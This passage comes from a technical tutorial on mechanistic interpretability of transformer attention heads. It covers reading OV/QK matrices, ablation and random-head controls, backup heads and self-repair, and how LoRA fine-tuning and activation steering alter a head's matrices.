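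Another head seemed to attend between places and people without any clear pattern. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each describe five cities as "all cities in" one country, although one of the five is in a different country. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the country's own cities. The QK weights cause this by reversing the similarity between a country and its own cities. Their vectors have an average cosine similarity of +0.17 in the residual stream and −0.47 after the query and key projections.

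In a text about a trip to Zambia, the same head attended strongly from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a". The feature pairs showed a Zambian feature at "a", and the researchers traced it to an earlier head that had attended to the name of a Zambian charity and written the feature there. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. This is K-composition in a large model, and no list of tokens would have explained it. Substituting other African countries also reduced the attention, to a median of 0.27, which weakens the evidence from the replacement test.

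### Reading with and without data

A reading from weights alone covers every possible input, including ones that no test set contains. In the largest-number models it is also nearly complete, because the head's inputs are known exactly and there are only 64 of them. Later heads in a language model have many more possible inputs, which aren't known exactly because they depend on earlier layers. The QK matrix doesn't show which directions those inputs use or which candidates will compete for attention. This is a practical problem, given the evidence that important contributions often come from small singular values.

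Recorded data fill these gaps. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, go furthest in this direction and find interpretable subspaces from the covariances of queries and keys instead of from an SVD of the weights. One can also combine the two with very little data. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) measures how different two keys are to a head by the average squared change in score when one replaces the other. Without rotary positions, and in terms of residual-stream vectors, this is

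$$(x_1 - x_2)^T\, W_{QK}^T\, \Sigma\, W_{QK}\, (x_1 - x_2), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}\,[x_i x_i^T] ,$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two candidates and the average in $\Sigma$ is over attending tokens. It ignores directions that attending tokens never use, however strongly the QK matrix would respond to them.

But data show only how a head behaves on the sampled inputs. Luger and colleagues studied a head that, among other things, attends between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". Every feature pair they examined fitted the simple rule that the head does this for all years from 1000 to 1999. When they tested each year, however, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. A QK table would list the scores for all the suffixes at once and might have shown the cutoff, provided that token embeddings are close enough to what this early head reads.

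## Testing a reading on the running model

A label for an OV or QK direction is a prediction about what the model will do. The weakest test is to check whether real inputs use the direction. A stronger test is to remove the direction and measure the effect on the output, and the strongest is to replace the head's whole matrix with the structure it supposedly has. Each result needs a comparison with random directions or heads of similar size, because almost any change to a network alters its output a little.

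### Do real inputs use the direction?

An OV matrix's piece $k$ adds $\sigma_k a_k u_k$ to the residual stream, where $a_k = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_k \cdot x_j$ is its activation. If a direction supposedly represents gender, its activation should differ between prompts about men and prompts about women. Ahmad and colleagues checked this in *Beyond Components*, using GPT-2 Small and prompts such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't", which the model should complete with "he". Two of the directions both promote feminine words:

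| Direction | Top tokens | Strength | Activation, "he" prompts | Activation, "she" prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, head 7 | herself, Her, her | 22.07 | 0.755 | 0.774 |
| Second-to-last layer, head 9 | her, she, She | 9.15 | −0.273 | 0.652 |

Multiplying the difference in activation by the strength gives about 0.4 for the first direction and 8.5 for the second. The first is much stronger in the weights, but it writes nearly the same amount whatever the person's gender, so on these prompts it acts like a constant bias term.

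A whole matrix can also behave differently on real inputs than on random ones. In *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, Bhargav and Gu (2024) trained a three-layer transformer to continue sequences in which each vector is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus a constant vector. Plots of the first layer's OV matrices didn't look like copying. But a straight line relating the coordinates of real residual-stream vectors to those of the OV output explained 83% of the variance, compared with an average of 60% for random vectors.

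### Removing single directions

Removing one piece of an OV matrix subtracts $\sigma_k a_k u_k$ from the head's output. If $a_k$ is close to 0.75 on every prompt, this also removes a nearly constant term that later layers may rely on. Researchers therefore often replace $a_k$ with its average over many prompts (mean ablation) or its value on another prompt (patching). For a QK matrix, they subtract the piece's contribution from the attention scores and recompute the softmax.

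Ahmad and colleagues used training to find out which directions a task needs. They decomposed the OV and QK matrices of every head in GPT-2 Small and both matrices of every MLP, about 37,000 directions in all, and multiplied each singular value by a mask $m_k$ between 0 and 1. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted only the masks to minimise

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_m) + \lambda \sum_k m_k .$$

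The first term measures how far the masked model's predictions, $p_m$, are from the original model's, $p$, and the second pushes the masks towards zero. As the mask of an OV or MLP direction falls, values from a slightly altered prompt with a different answer replace the direction's contribution, while QK directions shrink without being replaced.

| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / full model | Exact match |
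|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | 8.7% (about 3,200) | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater-than | 4.8% (about 1,800) | 0.23 | not given | 0.33 |
| Gender pronouns | 3.2% (about 1,200) | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

In the greater-than task, the model must complete a sentence such as "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" with a later year. Exact match seems to be the share of prompts on which the masked and full models make the same top prediction. The two usually disagree on greater-than, but both may be right because many years would be correct. A few per cent of the directions therefore reproduce the full model's behaviour well on the pronoun task and less faithfully on the other two, and even 1,200 directions are too many to inspect by hand.

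The masks show that a set of directions is roughly sufficient, but they don't show what each direction does. A direction's mask may be near zero because other directions can substitute for it. In one head that matters for the greater-than task, a QK direction gave its highest score to the end of the first year on 90.9% of prompts, yet its mask was almost zero. Several other directions in the head favoured the same token and had masks of 1. Ahmad and colleagues also say that their chosen directions did much better than random ones or those with the largest singular values, but they give no figures.

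To test the gender directions, they then took each one with a high mask, replaced its activation with the average from prompts about the other gender, and added the resulting change to the residual stream after the last layer. On "he" prompts, the average logit difference in favour of "he" fell from 2.53 to −1.10, and 83.5% of the "he" predictions became "she". On "she" prompts, the average difference in favour of "she" fell only from 2.84 to 1.01, and 4.7% of predictions flipped. Multiplying the change by five flipped every prediction in both groups.

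The unmultiplied swap is the informative one because it uses amounts that the model produces. A large enough push along a direction that promotes "she" will make the model predict "she" whether or not it normally uses that direction. The edit also comes after the last layer, so it measures only the directions' direct effect on the logits, not any effect they would have had through later layers. None of the swaps was compared with an edit of the same size along a random direction.

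### Replacing the whole matrix

If a reading of a matrix is complete, the model should work just as well with a matrix built from that reading in its place. Bhargav and Gu tested this on the last layer of their recurrence model. The QK matrices there looked like the identity matrix, which would make each vector attend to vectors similar to itself. The OV matrices looked like the negative of the identity, so the heads would subtract whatever they attended to.

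In this model $d_{head}$ is 64 and $d_{model}$ is 128, so the limit on a QK matrix's rank rules out the full identity. Bhargav and Gu therefore chose a random $W_Q$ and set $W_K$ to the transpose of its pseudoinverse, the closest thing a non-square matrix has to an inverse. The product,

$$W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K = P ,$$

projects vectors onto a random 64-dimensional subspace and acts as the identity within it. They made this replacement in the five heads, out of eight in the layer, whose QK matrices most resembled the identity. The model's mean squared error stayed at 0.0001.

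This is a demanding test in principle, since it discards every detail of the trained matrices. But the result is weaker than it looks. An error that rounds to 0.0001 could have nearly tripled without changing the printed figure. Replacing the whole middle layer's outputs with their averages raised the error only to 0.0002, so this model tolerates large changes. Bhargav and Gu don't report what happens when they remove the five heads or give them random QK matrices. If the error stayed at 0.0001 in those cases too, the heads' attention would hardly matter, and the replacement would be no evidence that the identity describes their QK matrices.

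Uniform attention would be a good control. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) describes a version that gives each of the first $i+1$ tokens a weight of $1/(i+1)$, which removes dependence on content but leaves the OV matrix in place. The identity reading would gain real support if uniform attention and random QK matrices of the same size both raised the error and the low-rank identity didn't. The test would also be harder in a language model, because a 64-dimensional projection keeps half of the directions here but only a twelfth in GPT-2 Small.

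### Random heads as a control

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, starts from what heads output on real inputs instead of from their weights. The method collects a head's output at one position across many prompts, before $W_O$, and computes the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the resulting table. From these it computes

$$\mathrm{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2} ,$$

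which is 1 if all the outputs lie along one line and $d_{head}$ if they spread evenly over every dimension. A head whose OV matrix has full rank can still have a PR near 1 if it always attends to the same token. Xu adds up the excess over 1 during training to rank heads, then checks where the highest-ranked ones attend, and finally removes them.

The clearest example is a model with 51 million parameters that had to recall a codeword from earlier in the text. The PR of four first-layer heads rose from about 2 to about 22 as the model learned the task. These heads attended to the codeword 42 to 95 times as much as to a typical position. Removing heads had these effects:

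| Heads removed | Codeword accuracy | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 1.706 |
| The four heads | 0.151 | 1.823 |
| The most important of the four | 0.596 | 1.725 |
| Four other first-layer heads | 0.847 | 1.802 |
| All 16 first-layer heads | 0.129 | 3.963 |

Removing the four other heads affected ordinary text about as much but left codeword accuracy unchanged, which is strong evidence that the chosen four do this task. The evidence from a second training run of the same model is less clear. In that run, the method picked four heads in the last two layers, and removing them cut accuracy from 0.526 to 0.273. Removing the first run's four first-layer heads from this model cut it to 0.251. Xu concludes that both runs use those heads. But heads with the same number in separate training runs need not have the same function, so perhaps removing any four first-layer heads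 would have hurt this model. Xu reports no first-layer control for it.

In larger models, the attention check is more useful than the spectral ranking for finding induction heads. In Pythia-410M, removing the six heads with the highest spectral ranking lowered accuracy on an induction test from 3.7% to 2.1%. Removing the 11 heads that attended most like induction heads lowered it to zero, and only three of those 11 were among the top 30 in the spectral ranking.

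The effect of removing random control heads also varies. In Pythia 1B, Xu removed one set of random heads from the same layers as the induction heads, and induction accuracy rose from 4.05% to 36.05%. Removing eight other random sets gave accuracies from 0.65% to 28.30%. Xu recommends testing at least five random sets whenever a control has a large or surprising effect.

The right attention pattern doesn't guarantee an effect either. Xu's *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) tests name movers, heads that attend to the name the model should output in the IOI task. Removing five name movers from Pythia 1B raised accuracy by 7 percentage points, compared with an average of 2.7 for ten random sets. Removing the heads that attend to the previous token lowered it by 82 points. Xu therefore classes the name movers as correlates, not causes. But removing five heads that attend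 to the wrong name lowered accuracy by 33 points, and removing both these heads and the name movers lowered it by 53. The name movers therefore seem to matter once other heads are gone, which testing each group separately can't detect.

### Backup heads

The best-known case of one head compensating for another's removal is in GPT-2 Small. Three name movers help write the correct name in the IOI task. The correct name originally leads the wrong one by 2.57 logits, and removing all three heads changes that lead by only 0.28. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, attribute this to eight backup heads that other researchers had already identified. Removing the name movers and backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

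To find backups, Gong and colleagues measured how much removing each head changed the output, first in the original model and then with the name movers already removed. They ranked the heads by how much this effect grew. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the original model. As controls, they chose the 16 of 5,000 random three-head sets that best matched the name movers in depth, damage and change in output. When they removed these sets instead, the figure fell to 40%, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers rather than to any damage.

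The usual sign of a backup is a small drop in performance after an ablation, along with changes in what later heads contribute. Removing the earlier heads while holding the later ones at their original outputs shows how much the later heads were compensating for the removal. Gong and colleagues found that holding the later heads fixed in this way sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct name.

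Normalisation can hide the effect of removing a head even when no backup head compensates. Removing the head's output may shorten the residual-stream vector, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) demonstrates this for a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, where no later component could have compensated. Holding the normalisation scale at its original value removes this amplification.

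Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups switch on at all. They argue that the later components were already opposing the removed one, and that removing it merely releases their opposition. They tested this on four language models that judged whether statements were true. In each, one or two MLP neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. If a neuron's activation is $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its false or true counterpart, they set it to

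$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a + a'}{2} - \frac{\lambda}{2}(a' - a) ,$$

which is the normal value at $\lambda = 1$, the midpoint at 0 and the counterpart's value at −1. A backup that switches on should do nothing until $\lambda$ falls far enough, while a component that was already opposing the neuron should respond in proportion. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a reliable linear response, and 52 of those opposed the neuron. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the response at two others fairly well. Those two lay between the fitted values, so the result favours a smooth response but doesn't rule out a gentle curve.

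Both accounts may be partly right. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removes ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. The backup response grows as more heads are removed, and the heads that normally suppress copying gradually stop doing so. Cutting only the direct connection to selected backup heads doesn't produce the same response, so the backup heads must respond partly through other routes. Under either account, holding later components fixed shows how much of the effect their response hid.

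### Activations the model never produces

Setting an activation to zero or multiplying it by 20 may give later layers an input unlike any they received in training. Performance can then drop because the input is strange rather than because the information is lost. One sign of this is that the result depends heavily on whether the researcher replaced the activation with zero, its mean or a value from another prompt. Another is a general rise in loss on ordinary text.

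Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu's scale helps explain why these methods disagree. Ablating to zero or to the mean corresponds to different values of $\lambda$ on different prompts, so an ablation may barely disturb one prompt and overshoot the opposite answer on another. Beyond $\lambda = -1$, the response flattened and the linear rule no longer held. The best control uses activations from real prompts and stays within their natural range. Adding a random change of the same length at the same place shows how much damage comes from the disturbance alone.

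### Labels that fit too easily

A language model that writes a label usually sees only the texts where a direction is most active, so it may describe what they have in common but miss the limits of the pattern. In the tests of ACC++ described earlier, the judge compared those texts with random ones, a test that a vague label can pass. "People's names" might separate the two sets even if the direction responds only to a name's second mention. To catch this, one can use the label to predict activations on new texts, including near misses, and check that labels from other directions predict them less well.

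People can overinterpret directions too. Ahmad and colleagues report that one QK direction favors the correct name in the IOI task, based on it scoring that name higher in 54–59% of cases. Chance would give about 50%, since there are two names.

Even an accurate label may describe something that has no effect, like the last-layer gender direction. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu used the weights to choose directions that write words for truth or falsity. In the unmodified models, some of these directions had no effect on the answer, and others lowered the correct answer's score. One Gemma neuron lowered it by 2.1, compared with an effect of 9.5 for the whole model. A researcher can detect both problems by removing a direction at its natural activation and recording the sign of the effect as well as its size.

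### A checklist for claims about a head

- Does the direction's activation on real prompts change with the thing it supposedly represents?
- Did the researchers remove or swap it at its natural size, and did the output change in the predicted direction?
- Did several random directions or heads, matched for size and layer, have a clearly smaller effect?
- If removal did little, did they also hold later heads and the normalisation fixed?
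- If they replaced a matrix and nothing changed, did a random matrix or uniform attention make the model worse?
- Did the label predict behaviour on new texts, including near misses?
- Does the result hold for other wordings of the task, and does performance on unrelated text stay about the same?

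## Calculating what fine-tuning changed in a head

A head's OV matrix is the same size before and after fine-tuning, so a researcher can subtract the old matrix from the new one to see what training changed. Training changes the OV matrix only by adjusting its factors, the value and output matrices, and LoRA often adjusts only one of them. This limits what the difference can look like, whatever the training data, so a researcher needs to know which factors could change before interpreting the difference.

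### Expanding the change

If fine-tuning changes $W_O$ by $\Delta W_O$ and $W_V$ by $\Delta W_V$, the new OV matrix is $(W_O + \Delta W_O)(W_V + \Delta W_V)$. Multiplying this out and subtracting the original $W_O W_V$ leaves

$$\Delta W_{OV} = W_O\,\Delta W_V + \Delta W_O\,W_V + \Delta W_O\,\Delta W_V .$$

The term $W_O\,\Delta W_V$ represents new information that the head reads and writes through its original output weights. The term $\Delta W_O\,W_V$ represents information the head already read but now writes differently. The product of the two changes, $\Delta W_O\,\Delta W_V$, is nonzero only if training changed both matrices. If each matrix changes by about 1%, this product is typically about 0.01% of the size of the OV matrix.

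The QK matrix changes in the same way:

$$\Delta W_{QK} = \Delta W_Q^T\,W_K + W_Q^T\,\Delta W_K + \Delta W_Q^T\,\Delta W_K .$$

Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, write out the equivalent expansion for a single attention score. With $\Delta q_i = \Delta W_Q x_i$ and $\Delta k_j = \Delta W_K x_j$, the score changes by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}\left[\,q_i \cdot \Delta k_j + \Delta q_i \cdot k_j + \Delta q_i \cdot \Delta k_j\,\right].$$

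If the model uses rotary position embeddings, the rotation $R_{j-i}$ goes between the two factors of every term. If training also changed the normalisation scale, each model's factors must include that model's own scale before the subtraction.

These formulas compare the two heads on the same input vectors. Fine-tuning usually changes earlier layers too, so the vectors reaching the head are different. A head can therefore behave differently even if its own weights haven't changed.

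### What each placement of LoRA permits

LoRA adds a product $BA$ of rank $r$ to a weight matrix that covers all the heads in a layer. For the value matrix, head $h$ uses its own rows of $B$ (or, in grouped-query attention, the rows it shares with its group), written $B_h$, and the whole of $A$. For the output matrix, it uses the whole of $B$ and its own columns of $A$, written $A_h$. ($A_{ij}$ is still an attention weight.) Substituting these into the expansion gives the change for each placement:

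| LoRA on | Change in the head's matrix | Can be new | Stays within the old directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | $W_O B_h A$ | What the head reads | What it writes |
| Outputs | $B A_h W_V$ | What the head writes | What it reads |
| Queries | $A^T B_h^T W_K$ | What matters in the attending token | What matters in the candidate |
| Keys | $W_Q^T B_h A$ | What matters in the candidate | What matters in the attending token |

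Applying LoRA only to $W_V$ leaves every output of the head a combination of the columns of $W_O$. The head can learn to read a feature it didn't read before, but it can only write that feature along directions it could already write to. Applying LoRA only to $W_O$ lets the head write in new directions, but it still can't read any feature that $W_V$ maps to zero.

Hu and colleagues mostly adapted the query and value matrices. A head trained this way can attend based on new features of the attending token and read new features from the attended token. Because its key and output matrices don't change, it can't choose between tokens by a feature that its keys didn't already encode, or write outside its old output directions.

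This limit applies to single heads. Llama 3 8B's 32 output blocks together form a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, and if that matrix has full rank, the layer can write in any direction. Training the values could therefore produce an unfamiliar output through a different head, if that head attends to the right token.

If LoRA has rank $r$ on both values and outputs, grouping the terms gives

$$\Delta W_{OV} = W_O\,\Delta W_V + \Delta W_O\,(W_V + \Delta W_V) .$$

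Each part has rank at most $r$, so the change has rank at most $2r$. *How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?* (Conangla Planes, 2026) uses the same grouping for the QK matrix, where the limit is the sum of the query and key ranks. With rotary position embeddings, this limit holds separately at each distance between tokens.

The fine-tuned matrix still has rank at most $d_{head}$, so not every change of rank $2r$ is possible. A head that already uses all 128 of its dimensions can't add a 129th, so it has to replace or redirect something it already does. Full fine-tuning has no limit $r$, but the change still has rank at most $2d_{head}$, because it is the difference of two matrices of rank at most $d_{head}$.

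All 32 heads in a layer of Llama 3 8B share the eight new read directions that a rank-8 value adapter provides. The four heads that share a value head also share its slice of the adapter, so they get the same mixture of these directions. An output adapter of the same rank provides eight new write directions, and each head has its own mixture of them. Conangla Planes points out that this differs from giving each head its own adapter, because one direction of a shared adapter can serve several heads. If ten heads in a layer all start to read the same feature after LoRA training, that is weaker evidence than ten independent findings, because the changes to those heads come from the same small set of directions.

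### The three-coordinate head after training

The head from the first section, with $W_V = [1,0,0]$ and $W_O = [0,2,0]^T$, read the first coordinate and wrote into the second. Suppose training produces

$$\Delta W_V = [0,0,1], \qquad \Delta W_O = [0,0,1]^T .$$

With the value change alone, the new OV matrix is

$$W_{OV} + W_O\,\Delta W_V = \begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\2&0&2\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

The head now reads the third coordinate as well as the first but still writes only into the second. With the output change alone, it is

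$$W_{OV} + \Delta W_O\,W_V = \begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\2&0&0\\1&0&0\end{bmatrix},$$

so the head still reads only the first coordinate but writes into the second and third. When training makes both changes, the difference from the original matrix is

$$\Delta W_{OV} = \begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&2\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\1&0&0\end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&1\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&2\\1&0&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

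The two nonzero rows aren't multiples of each other, so this change has rank two, the maximum of $2r$ for $r = 1$. The new OV matrix has rank one, however, because it is $[0,2,1]^T$ times $[1,0,1]$. The head still has a single piece, but both of its directions have changed.

On the two-token text from the first section, the head attended to the first token with weight 0.73 and to the second with weight 0.27, and wrote $[0,\,1.46,\,0]^T$. These weights stay the same because the queries and keys haven't changed. The value change alone would raise the output to $[0,\,2,\,0]^T$, and the output change alone would give $[0,\,1.46,\,0.73]^T$. Adding both effects to the original output gives $[0,\,2,\,0.73]^T$, but the head with both changes writes $[0,\,2,\,1]^T$. The difference of 0.27 in the third coordinate comes from $\Delta W_O\,\Delta W_V$, which carries the second token's third coordinate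 into the output's third coordinate.

### Rank-one changes and steering

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its internal values while it runs. *Why Steering Works* (2026) treats such a vector as a change to a layer's bias, which puts steering and fine-tuning in the same form. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, examines when a rank-one LoRA update has the same effect as steering. It answers the question for linear attention, a simplified form in which the scores serve as attention weights without a softmax:

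$$h(x)_i = \sum_j (x_i^T W_{QK}\,x_j)\, W_{OV}\,x_j .$$

The paper proves that, in this setting, a rank-one change to values or outputs always shifts the residual stream along one fixed direction. A rank-one change to queries or keys shifts it in directions that depend on the context.

The proof for values takes one line. A rank-one change has the form $\Delta W_V = b\,a^T$, so the head's output changes by

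$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_O\,b\,a^T x_j = \Big(\sum_j A_{ij}\; a \cdot x_j\Big)\, W_O\,b .$$

The bracket is a single number, and $W_O b$ is the same vector for every text. For outputs, where $\Delta W_O = b\,a^T$ and $b$ now has length $d_{model}$, the change is

$$\Big(\sum_j A_{ij}\; a \cdot W_V x_j\Big)\, b ,$$

which always lies along $b$. The text determines the size and sign of the shift, but not its line. Neither step uses linear attention, because changing a head's values or outputs doesn't affect its attention weights. Both results therefore hold for an ordinary softmax head too.

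For queries, let $\Delta W_Q = b\,a^T$ and $k = W_K^T b$. The score changes by $(a \cdot x_i)(k \cdot x_j)$, and under linear attention the head's output changes by

$$(a \cdot x_i) \sum_j (k \cdot x_j)\, W_{OV}\,x_j = (a \cdot x_i)\; W_{OV}\,S\,k, \qquad S = \sum_j x_j x_j^T .$$

The matrix $S$ contains the vectors of the tokens in the context, so the direction of $S k$ can change with the context. Suppose the OV matrix copies two coordinates unchanged and $k = [1,1]^T$. A context made of vectors $[1,0]^T$ then produces a shift along the first coordinate, and a context made of vectors $[0,1]^T$ produces a shift along the second. For keys, with $\Delta W_K = b\,a^T$, the shift is $(x_i^T W_Q^T b)\,W_{OV}\,S\,a$, whose direction can also change with the context. If $S$ is nearly the same in every context apart from its overall size, the shift stays close to one line. How closely a query or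 key update resembles steering therefore depends on the data.

With a softmax, the same calculation works for small changes. Leaving out the constant $\sqrt{d_{head}}$, the shift is approximately

$$(a \cdot x_i)\; W_{OV}\,C_i\,k ,$$

where $C_i$ is the covariance of the candidates' vectors, weighted by how much attention each receives. A head that already gives nearly all its attention to one token has a $C_i$ close to zero, and a small query change then does almost nothing.

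The paper's experiments agree with its theorem. Value and output updates produced activation shifts of exactly rank one. Query and key updates produced shifts that were less concentrated in one direction, and needed larger weight changes for a comparable effect on behaviour. When all the attention matrices could change, applying parts of the update separately showed that queries and keys contributed meaningfully, and that their effect didn't just add to that of values and outputs. Some interaction is unavoidable, because if training changes both the attention weights and the OV matrix, the output gains a term $\sum_j \Delta A_{ij}\,\Delta W_{OV}\,x_j$ that neither change would produce alone.

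The value result needs more care in a layer with several heads. A shared rank-one value adapter gives each head a slice of $b$, and the layer's output shifts by

$$\sum_h \Big(\sum_j A^{h}_{ij}\; a \cdot x_j\Big)\, W_O^{h}\,b_h .$$

The heads attend to different tokens, so the bracketed numbers vary independently, and the total shift can move in as many directions as there are heads. With a rank-one output adapter, the shift stays along one line because every head writes along the same $b$. Later layers respond nonlinearly, so even a shift that starts along one line can leave that line by the end of the model.

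### Steering that matches fine-tuning

A rank-one value update shifts the head's output along a fixed line, but the bracketed number, which sets how far, varies with the text. That number is constant if every token has the same projection onto $a$. Training can come close to this by aligning $a$ with the large component that residual-stream vectors often share. The update then works like a steering vector.

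There is some evidence that a fixed vector can be enough. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) compared steering vectors with LoRA on tasks in which a model must implicitly use information from its fine-tuning data. Steering vectors did as well as LoRA or better, except on tasks with a backdoor, where a trigger should change the model's behaviour.

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, derive a more general equivalence, but for MLPs. They take the gated MLP found in most current models,

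$$\mathrm{GLU}(x) = W_d\,\big(\phi(W_g x) \odot W_u x\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching coordinates and $\phi$ is a nonlinear function. To first order, changing the input by $\Delta x$ has the same form of effect as changing $W_g$ and $W_u$, with $W_g\,\Delta x$ in place of $\Delta W_g\,x$ and likewise for $W_u$. Changing $W_d$ adds a further term, $\Delta W_d\,m$, where $m$ is the vector that $W_d$ multiplies. Steering the MLP's input can't supply this term in general, but steering its output can.

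Adding a steering vector $\Delta x$ to every token a head attends to shifts the head's output by $W_{OV}\,\Delta x$, if the attention stays fixed. This shift lies within the directions the head could already write in before fine-tuning, so it can imitate an update to $W_V$ but not an update to $W_O$ that writes in new directions. Imitating that kind of update requires steering after the head.

Adila and colleagues tested steering at the end of each block, after the model has added the MLP's output to the residual stream. On six benchmarks and four models, one trained vector per layer came within an average of 1.7 to 4.7 percentage points of full fine-tuning. For Qwen3 4B on ListOps, a long-context task, it fell 11.8 points short. Their main method came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning with at most 0.04% of the parameters, but it adds a low-rank function of the residual-stream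 vector, so the shift varies with the input.

These results show that shifting activations can reach much the same accuracy as fine-tuning, but not that fine-tuning works by making the same shifts. The derivation is also local, and Adila and colleagues caution that it may fail for large changes. Even where it holds, the two methods can express different functions. If a block computes $x + WF(x)$, updating $W$ leaves $x$ unchanged, whereas a linear adapter at the end of the block has to transform $x$ and $WF(x)$ together.

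*MetaSteer* (Jafari and colleagues) relies on control over where heads attend, which a fixed vector lacks. It trains LoRA on all four attention matrices using pairs of preferred and rejected responses, then applies the same update to concepts it wasn't trained on. On AxBench, a steering benchmark, its combined score for Llama 3.2 3B was 1.62, compared with 0.97 for prompting, the strongest reference method. On a personality benchmark, the two methods scored almost the same (4.93 and 4.94). These are comparisons of whole methods, so they are only indirect evidence that the AxBench gain came from changing where heads attend.

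### Measures for comparing two models

The simplest measure is the relative norm, $\lVert \Delta W_{OV} \rVert_F / \lVert W_{OV} \rVert_F$. It measures the size of the change but not its kind. Doubling an OV matrix and replacing it with zero both give a relative norm of 1.

The SVD of the change separates it into pieces by strength. If primes mark the fine-tuned factors, then

$$\Delta W_{OV} = \begin{bmatrix} W_O' & W_O \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} W_V' \\ -W_V \end{bmatrix},$$

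so the thin method described earlier works here too, with an inner matrix of 256 × 256 for Llama 3 8B. For LoRA, it is better to use the stored $B$ and $A$ than to subtract merged weights. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 can round each weight by up to about 0.4%, which may be larger than the change itself. The individual factors $B$ and $A$ are no more meaningful than a head's own factors, as Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026), in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, note, because $(BC)(C^{-1}A)$ is the same update for any invertible $C$.

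The pieces of the SVD may not match what training added. In the three-coordinate head, training added only the third coordinate to both factors. But the strongest piece of $\Delta W_{OV}$ reads $[0.23,\,0,\,0.97]$ and writes $[0,\,0.85,\,0.53]^T$, with a strength of 2.29. It mixes old and new directions because the pieces of an SVD must be perpendicular to one another.

Subspace overlap measures how much of the change stays within directions the head already used. If the columns of $P$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the columns of $W_O$, the share of the change that lies in the old write directions is

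$$\frac{\lVert P^T \Delta W_{OV} \rVert_F^2}{\lVert \Delta W_{OV} \rVert_F^2} .$$

This overlap is 1 if the change writes only in directions the head could already write in. For a random change in Llama 3 8B it averages 128/4,096, or about 3%. In the three-coordinate head it is 1 for the value change, 0 for the output change and 0.67 for both together. LoRA on values alone gives exactly 1 whatever the training data, so a high overlap there is not evidence of what the model learned. Testing whether fine-tuning reuses old directions, as Gentile and colleagues conclude it mostly does in CLIP, requires training that could have created new ones.

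Ignoring signs can cause a different error. Since an SVD may flip both directions of a piece, researchers often take the absolute value of each cosine similarity. But if training turned $W_{OV}$ into $-W_{OV}$, every absolute cosine would be 1 and every singular value would be unchanged, even though the head would now do the opposite of what it did. Multiplying the signed read cosine by the signed write cosine avoids this error, because the product stays the same when both directions flip and becomes negative when the head's effect has reversed.

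### Unstable singular vectors

It is tempting to match each singular vector of the original matrix to its nearest counterpart after training and interpret any that have moved. This fails when singular values are close. Consider

$$\begin{bmatrix}1.01&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{bmatrix}1.01&0.01\\0.01&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

The change has a relative norm of 1%, but it rotates both singular vectors by about 32 degrees. If the first entry is 2 instead of 1.01, the same change rotates them by only about half a degree. In both cases, the plane that the two vectors span doesn't move.

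The Davis–Kahan theorem limits such rotations to an amount proportional to the size of the change divided by the gap between the relevant eigenvalues and the rest (*Spectral Methods for Data Science*, 2020). Wedin extended the theorem to singular vectors, according to *Matrix Perturbation* (2023). In *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (2014), Yu, Wang and Samworth proved a version that needs only the gaps in the original matrix, which one can compute before training.

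In practice, the limit may be too loose to help. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) tested Wedin's version on language models with seven to eight billion parameters and found it vacuous for their actual singular values. A researcher therefore has to measure stability directly, for example by adding random changes with the same norm as $\Delta W_{OV}$ to the original matrix and measuring how far each singular vector rotates. If random changes rotate a vector as much as training did, its movement isn't informative. When several vectors have nearly equal singular values, the researcher should compare the subspaces they span instead of the individual vectors.

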